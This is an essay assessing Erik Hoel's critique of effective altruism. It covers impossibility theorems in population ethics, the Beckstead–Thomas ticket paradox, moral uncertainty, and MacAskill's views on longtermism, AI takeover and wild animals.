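On the EA Forum, where he comments as ErikHoel, Hoel answered the claim that every moral theory has repugnant conclusions by saying he was "not sure how one would prove this". For rankings of populations, the Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved something close to it. One of his theorems shows that no ranking can meet all five of these conditions:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
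- For some number of people, raising their lives from barely good to excellent matters at least as much as a slight gain for one other person.
- A slight loss to one well-off person can be worth it if enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level.
- For some number of people with bad lives, adding them is never better than adding any number of people with good lives.
- Adding enough excellent lives can be at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely good ones.

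None of the conditions mentions utilitarianism. Arrhenius assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive, but he doesn't assume that every pair of populations has a ranking. So Hoel can't avoid this result just by calling goods and evils partially ordered, and would have to say which of the five comparisons fails.

Arrhenius also assumes that a finite series of slight steps connects any two levels of welfare. Someone who believes in differences of kind can reject this assumption, and the philosopher Teruji Thomas has argued that we can't simply assume it. Rejecting it may be Hoel's best reply to the theorem, though it commits him to a break somewhere between an excellent life and a barely good one, as with the leg and the foot.

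Dean Spears and Mark Budolfson go further in "Repugnant Conclusions" (2021). They argue that any plausible ranking of populations by welfare implies some version of the repugnant conclusion, including rankings that philosophers designed to avoid it. Their versions allow for a background population that the choice doesn't affect. For example, if 10 billion people already live at welfare −100, adding 10 billion people at welfare 90 raises the average to −5, whereas adding a trillion people at welfare 1 raises it to 0. A utilitarian who cares about average welfare must therefore prefer adding the trillion lives barely worth living.

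The argument depends largely on which rankings count as plausible. A ranking that put excellent lives first and used other lives only to break ties would favour the 10 billion in this example, whatever the background population. One might also think that the misery of the people already there changes the case. But Hoel can no longer treat the repugnant conclusion as a problem only for views that add up totals.

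These results concern only which outcomes are better. Someone who believes in rights or duties can accept a repugnant ranking of outcomes and still deny that anyone must bring about the top-ranked one. Nobody has proved that every theory of right action requires repugnant acts.

### The devil's tickets

Richard Yetter Chappell, who co-wrote the utilitarianism textbook, replied to Hoel and other critics that everyone faces these puzzles. He argued that any complete moral theory must explain how to help people and how to act under uncertainty, and that a theory that avoids hard cases by leaving them out is incomplete.

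Chappell mainly criticized the intuitive idea that creating happy people is neither good nor bad. It implies that a future utopia is no better than a barren rock, and that a good enough party for people alive today could make up for human extinction. He suggests that anyone tempted by this trade imagine that Cleopatra had made it, ending humanity in her time. The repugnant conclusion also has a counterpart within one life. A vast number of drab but slightly pleasant moments would have more total value than a century in utopia, and nobody can solve that by saying that extra happy time has no value. Chappell hopes for a theory that avoids both the repugnant conclusion and the implication about the barren rock, but he admits that the known candidates have serious problems.

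He also corrected Hoel's description of Beckstead and Thomas's *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* as being about "how poorly utilitarianism does" with tiny probabilities and huge payoffs. In the first sentence of the working-paper version (2020), Beckstead and Thomas announce a result about "every theory of the value of uncertain prospects".

In their example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by only a thousandth, so each seems worth taking. After 50,000 swaps, the chance that your ticket works is below one in 10^21, and you die almost at once.

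If each swap is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory "reckless" if it has this implication, and Bankman-Fried's willingness to keep betting the Earth on double or nothing was reckless in much the same way. On a "timid" theory, the swaps stop being improvements at some point, however great the prize. Someone who follows such a theory can have to refuse a 0.1% cut in the chance of saving some group, even when the cut is made in order to save arbitrarily many more people. The remaining option is to give up transitivity.

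The paper does bear on utilitarianism, since Beckstead and Thomas note that the theory's best-supported versions are reckless about creating good lives. But Hoel's appeal to differences of kind doesn't resolve the paradox, because every ticket offers the same kind of good, years of happy life. He too would have to choose between recklessness, timidity and intransitivity.

A writer on the EA Forum replied to Chappell that these are puzzles only for some people. He would decide how many tickets to take by drawing balls from an urn, taking another ticket for each black ball and stopping at the first ball of another colour. If 90% of the balls were black, he would take nine tickets on average, and nine tickets give a 99.1% chance of a billion years. He thought this was a sensible balance and saw no reason why each choice had to express a general view about payoffs. Similarly, in population ethics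 he was happy to compare particular worlds but saw no need for a single ranking of them all.

Chappell replied that this was a procedure for choosing, not an account of which gambles are worth taking. The urn also leaves the puzzle unsolved, because adding a few more black balls would slightly raise the risk and greatly raise the likely prize, so there is no clear reason to stop at 90%. Still, a person can live perfectly well without an answer, and Chappell said that he would probably stop after some fixed number of tickets, though he couldn't easily justify refusing the next.

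### How easily a theory goes wrong

These results don't refute Hoel's fallback claim that theories differ in how readily they lead people to repugnant conclusions. A proof that every ranking fails somewhere doesn't show that all rankings fail equally often.

Rights and duties protect people from some of these conclusions by allowing them to do less than the best, but they don't remove the need to compare outcomes. As one forum reader told Hoel, philosophers who believe in rights still think it better to save 100 people than 10 at the same cost. The same puzzles arise when a government or donor has to choose between policies that violate nobody's rights.

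Hoel's main example of readiness is also weaker than it looks. He says that a world of slums full of lives barely worth living is "basically the state of the world" if people take utilitarianism literally. But the repugnant conclusion compares two populations and leaves out the resources each would need. On a planet with limited resources, a total utilitarian would not want everyone's life to be barely worth living, because each new person uses up resources just to reach the point where life is worth living.

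Suppose that point is an income of $1,000 a year, that each doubling of income adds the same amount of welfare, and that total income is fixed. Total welfare is then highest when everyone has about $2,718, which is *e* times the break-even income. Adding more people beyond this point would reduce the welfare of those already there by more than the new lives would add. This world would be crowded, and poor by American standards, which partly supports Hoel's prediction. But its people would live well above the "closest-to-intolerable conditions possible" that he predicts.

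## What is left without utilitarianism: longtermism and MacAskill's book

Hoel thinks longtermism makes effective altruism better, although its critics often present it as utilitarianism at its most extreme, with trillions of possible people outweighing everyone alive today. In his August essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, he gives longtermism as an example of how to dilute the poison of utilitarianism. In a tweet about the essay, he called longtermism "merely a dilution" of the movement's utilitarianism, and he told forum readers that promoting it would shift the movement away from "purely utilitarian causes".

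In his follow-up in The Intrinsic Perspective, Hoel turns to *What We Owe the Future*. He likes its causes, which include preventing AI from killing everyone, detecting asteroids, ending factory farming and avoiding economic stagnation. He calls them "degenerate", a biologist's word for a function that several different structures can perform. A conservative who wants to preserve a civilisation, a parent worried about grandchildren and a total utilitarian can all support asteroid detection.

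A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a project costs $40 million and cuts the chance of human extinction in the next decade by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, it saves 8,000 lives in expectation, or one for every $5,000. That is about what it costs to save a child's life through GiveWell's top charities, according to Chappell (2023) in *Why Not Effective Altruism?*. The calculation leaves out everyone who has yet to be born. It doesn't show that any real project is this effective, but a person could fund such a project without a theory of population ethics.

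The usual argument for prioritising the far future does depend on adding up lives, though. In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), Cowen asked whether effective altruists should oppose abortion because it reduces the number of people. MacAskill answered that even an extra billion people today would matter far less than avoiding extinction, because extinction would mean the loss of "trillions upon trillions of lives". In *The New Moral Mathematics*, the philosopher Kieran Setiya accepts that effective altruists need not be utilitarians and that they respect other people's rights. But he calls them "inveterate quantifiers", and thinks their calculations lead from simple premises to the radical conclusion that we should try to make future civilisation big.

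So Hoel's description fits longtermism's causes better than it fits the argument for putting them first. MacAskill expects the practical advice to become more ordinary. He told Cowen that "at some margin" longtermism turns into building a flourishing society, with good institutions, more innovation and more trust, which is close to the version Hoel wants.

### Compromising between theories

Hoel was less happy with the book's discussion of population ethics, which he said left the justification for longtermism looking like "a bit of a mess". He quoted MacAskill leaning towards the repugnant conclusion and saying that nobody should be extremely confident in any view in the field. In Hoel's reading, MacAskill gives up on settling the question and accepts a compromise between repugnant theories.

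MacAskill does lean that way. He told Cowen that the repugnant conclusion is the "least bad" of the available bullets to bite, and Hyde notes in *The Problem with Longtermism* that MacAskill co-signed a statement in 2021 that avoiding this conclusion should no longer be the central goal of population ethics. But he also told Cowen that he is not a utilitarian. Although utilitarianism is the view he is "most inclined to argue for in seminar rooms", he thinks we should give some credence to several moral views and find a compromise between them.

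A compromise between two moral theories can avoid the repugnant conclusion even if one of them implies it. For example, on a critical-level view, a new life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some threshold, say 10. Someone who gives this view and total utilitarianism equal weight and averages their scores will count each new life as its welfare minus 5. Ten billion people at welfare 90 then score 850 billion, while each person at welfare 1 scores −4, so no number of lives barely worth living can outweigh the smaller, happier population.

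The compromise has its own ugly result. It ranks adding 100 people in torment at welfare −100, which scores −10,500, above adding 10,000 people with slightly good lives, which scores −40,000. Hoel is right that MacAskill has no clean solution, but his complaint would be stronger if the compromise made no difference to what MacAskill would do.

Weighing several moral views does make a difference. When Cowen offered MacAskill a double-or-nothing bet on the world, which Bankman-Fried had accepted, MacAskill said that this approach would require much better odds. Cowen then offered a 90% chance of winning, played 200 times. The chance of winning every round is below one in a billion, and MacAskill had no ready answer beyond saying that better odds made the gamble more defensible.

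### AI takeover and the mound of dirt

Hoel blames the book's worst passages on a view of good and evil as "big mounds of dirt". Dirt is fungible, so any shovelful can replace any other. If good is like dirt, you can always trade some good here for more good there, and a bigger mound of good is always better. This restates the arbitrage argument. The metaphor describes total utilitarianism fairly well, though a utilitarian would add that good and evil consist of things that happen to somebody.

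Hoel's main example is MacAskill's discussion of AI takeover. MacAskill writes that, unlike a pandemic that wipes out humanity and leaves nobody to rebuild, AI agents that killed us would carry on civilisation, perhaps for billions of years. He calls it "an open question how good or bad such a civilization would be". Hoel found this "tepid" and objected that the only reason MacAskill gives there for preventing a takeover is that the AI might lock in bad values for a very long time. On the mound-of-dirt view, Hoel argues, enough blissful machines would make up for the genocide.

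The passage compares what would follow two disasters, and someone can accept the comparison while thinking both are monstrous. A utilitarian also counts the killing of eight billion people as an enormous loss. Hoel's paraphrase, that the genocide would be bad "only if the wrong values got locked-in", leaves out those deaths, but he is right that a total utilitarian must accept that a good enough successor could outweigh them. MacAskill also introduces his comparison as one made "from a moral perspective", which is a cold way to begin if he meant only the effect on the distant future.

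His conversation with Cowen, a month before the book came out, suggests two further reasons to fear a takeover. One is that the successors might not be conscious. MacAskill noted that future beings might have no conscious experiences, and he favours hedonism, the theory that only such experiences make a life go well or badly. On that theory, a solar system full of machines that feel nothing would be worth nothing. This reason is utilitarian, and it doesn't depend on which values the machines hold.

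The other reason is partiality. When Cowen asked about intelligent aliens, MacAskill said it was a toss-up whether their civilisation would be better than ours. He still gave human civilisation some extra weight, because he puts some credence in a view that favours humans. Cowen was sure that MacAskill would fight on the human side in a war, and thought this showed that nobody really escapes partiality. The extra weight MacAskill gives humans is probably much less than most people would want, so Hoel's worry about putting readers off remains.

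The book's limits on doing harm don't settle Hoel's question, which is how bad an AI takeover would itself be. In *A personal statement on FTX*, MacAskill cited sections of the book as evidence that he had long opposed "ends justify the means" reasoning. A rule against harming people would forbid anyone to help an AI replace humanity, even for the sake of a wonderful machine civilisation, but it only covers what we may do.

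### Wild animals

Hoel objects even more strongly to what MacAskill writes about wild animals. The post *Editing wild animals is underexplored in What We Owe the Future* quotes more of the passage than Hoel does. MacAskill first says that humans have probably reduced animal populations over the last forty years, though the evidence is limited and conflicting. He then says that *if* wild animals' lives are worse than nothing on average, which he finds "plausible (though uncertain)", we reach the "dizzying conclusion" that humanity's growth has been good from the animals' own perspective.

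Hoel quotes MacAskill's uncertainty about wild animals but ignores it when he says that MacAskill gives them "negative moral value" and is advocating more displacement and killing. Someone can think a creature's life contains more suffering than pleasure without thinking the creature worthless, since its suffering would hardly matter if it were. MacAskill also told Cowen that he had "no idea" whether ants, if they are conscious, have good lives, and that he would be wary of "just paving over the jungle" on such weak evidence.

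The same post quotes Brian Tomasik, who went further and wrote in 2016 that people should generally encourage the loss of wildlife habitat. The post objects that we would never reason this way about a town suffering from war or disease. We would try to relieve the suffering, and the post suggests doing the same for animals by editing their genes so that they suffer less. This reply accepts that animal suffering matters and does not rely on an appeal to the natural order.

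Hoel prefers such an appeal. He thinks MacAskill has missed an old truth, which he traces to Plato, that "it is a good when creatures enact their nature." A polar bear should be the best polar bear it can be, even if that means eating seals, and people who stop it are doing wrong. This explains why most of us would be sorry to see the last polar bear die even if seals were better off, which is hard to explain by counting pleasures and pains.

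Appealing to a creature's nature doesn't work well as a general principle. The Guinea worm enacts its nature by growing inside a person and coming out through a painful blister, yet hardly anyone objects to the campaign to eradicate it. When the bear kills a seal, it stops the seal from living out its own nature. A cod can lay millions of eggs, and almost all the young that hatch die before they can live as adult cod do, so our world is not obviously one where creatures fulfil their nature. Elsewhere in the essay, Hoel offers "platonic essences" only as one possible alternative to utilitarianism, and the idea would need much more work before it could replace it.

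### Whether the diluted version is empty

In the follow-up, Hoel jokes that finding a true utilitarian in the movement is as hard as finding a true Scotsman. He suspects that leaders who deny being utilitarians have only given up one version of utilitarianism or diluted the theory slightly. MacAskill's account partly supports this, since he divides his belief among several moral views but is especially drawn to utilitarianism.

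However, the founders' sympathy for utilitarianism doesn't commit the movement to it. One forum reader said that if Hoel's "utilitarian core" meant that utilitarianism motivated many of the founders, he had a good point, but it didn't follow that the movement inherits the theory's worst implications. Another compared Hoel to a pro-life, free-market Buddhist who decides that he can't be a Republican because Christianity is false. Nathan Young recalled that about 70% of effective altruists were consequentialists. If that is roughly right, Hoel has good reason to treat utilitarianism as an influence, but members of a movement can share a view that the movement doesn't require.

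Effective altruism's stated principles don't require utilitarianism. Clark and Pummer, in *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, follow MacAskill in describing it as a project of doing the most good "subject to not violating side-constraints", which are limits on what we may do to people for the sake of better results. Chappell describes its philosophy as "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". He thinks promoting everyone's welfare should be one of a person's central projects, though not necessarily the only one, and that people can pursue it within whatever rights and duties they accept.

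Hoel's dilemma implies that little of interest is left in effective altruism once so much utilitarianism is removed. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, disputed this on the forum. He described effective altruism as "maximising global wellbeing while respecting other values". By his estimate, at most a couple of percent of American philanthropy supports evidence-backed global health, and far less than 1% goes to AI safety, pandemic prevention and ending factory farming combined. If effective altruists merely shared everyone else's wish to do good, it would be odd for them to spend so differently from other donors.

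Hoel replied that as the philosophy gets weaker, the movement comes closer to "fund cool stuff no one else is really doing". Todd answered that the diluted version still seemed to imply interesting and important things. His figures don't quite prove this, because a fund for cool stuff would also spend its money in unusual ways. Finding something that the diluted version rules out would help show that it has content.

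The diluted principle rules out many kinds of giving. MacAskill told Cowen that he loves ScotsCare as an example of inefficiency. The charity has helped poor Scots in London since the early seventeenth century, when Scots there were poor immigrants. Cowen defended donations to opera, arguing that great works keep the ideals of liberty alive. MacAskill doubted that funding an extra run would compare well with other ways of doing good, even with optimistic assumptions about how many people it would reach. A donor can accept this reasoning while believing firmly in rights.

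Chappell's harder case starts from a claim by the head of Oxfam GB that it would be wrong to work only where schooling is cheap, because that would abandon children in places like South Sudan. Chappell supposes that the same money could educate 100 children there or 1,000 in Bangladesh. Choosing South Sudan would leave 900 more children without help, and he thinks individuals matter here, not the groups they belong to. Many people who run charities disagree with him, so the principle is hardly a platitude.

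Nathan Robinson unintentionally supplies more evidence of this. In Current Affairs he agreed with Hoel that effective altruists must choose between banality and horror, and concluded that bad philosophy had made the movement's intellectual core unsalvageable. But Hoel likes most of what effective altruists do, whereas Robinson attacks them for advising graduates to become bankers and for neglecting mass movements. He thinks taxing the rich would do more good than asking them to donate. He also calls longtermism "deeply disturbing" and objects to talk of colonising the universe and filling it with simulated people. Since they agree about the philosophy, Hoel and Robinson would have less to disagree about if the movement without its utilitarianism were as bland as water.

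Chappell's defence is also limited, because he argues only that some version of the project is worth pursuing and sets aside criticisms of the movement "as it actually exists" as a matter for sociology. Hoel's claim is largely about the actual movement, which he says is "always drawn toward" repugnant conclusions. In support, his follow-up paraphrases tweets by self-described effective altruists that he had seen in the previous couple of weeks, including one that suggests considering assassination bounties on leading AI researchers. A few tweets are weak evidence of how common such views are. But the one about assassination bounties concerns AI safety, which Hoel lists among the diluted causes, so reasoning about humanity's survival can still lead to repugnant conclusions.

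"Dilution" may also be the wrong word for what Chappell and Todd describe. An effective altruist who gives away 10% of her income can compare every use of that money almost exactly as a utilitarian would, yet ignore the theory when she buys her daughter a birthday present. She limits the calculations to part of her life but doesn't weaken them there. This limit stops Hoel's arbitrage before it reaches the national park, but it doesn't settle how much of her life the calculations should cover. Todd admitted that the line between wellbeing and other values is somewhat arbitrary, but he thought any moral view would need such cut-offs.

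Cowen pressed MacAskill on a similar point, suggesting that utilitarianism is a "mid-scale theory", useful for judging rent control or tariffs but not for running your own life or deciding the fate of nature. This is close to Hoel's comparison with Newton's laws. MacAskill asked at what point the reasoning is supposed to fail. If saving ten lives is better than saving one, he saw no reason for the rule to fail at a thousand, a million or a billion. Neither Cowen nor Hoel names such a point. But MacAskill also stops following the reasoning somewhere, getting off what he calls "the train to crazy town" when it would mean pursuing a tiny chance of infinite value, such as a heaven that might exist. He had no precise rule for where to stop either.

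### Whether the movement took Hoel's advice

Effective altruists had adopted much of Hoel's advice before he gave it, as he acknowledged by telling them they were "already on the right path". Their causes have stayed broad. In 2023 Chappell listed global health, animal welfare, global catastrophic risks such as pandemics and AI, and building the movement itself. The official definition he quotes does not mention utility or require any particular sacrifice.

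Effective altruists still use the calculations to make decisions, though, rather than as a fig leaf. Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's largest funders, gave $350 million in 2022 to charities that GiveWell recommends. GiveWell chooses them largely by estimating how much good each dollar does, and at $5,000 a life that sum would save about 70,000 people. The recent growth in the movement's funding and pledges fits Hoel's prediction that a broad, palatable movement would attract more people and money. But he also told effective altruists to stop worrying about whether AI safety does more good than mosquito nets, and many of them still think they should ask such questions.
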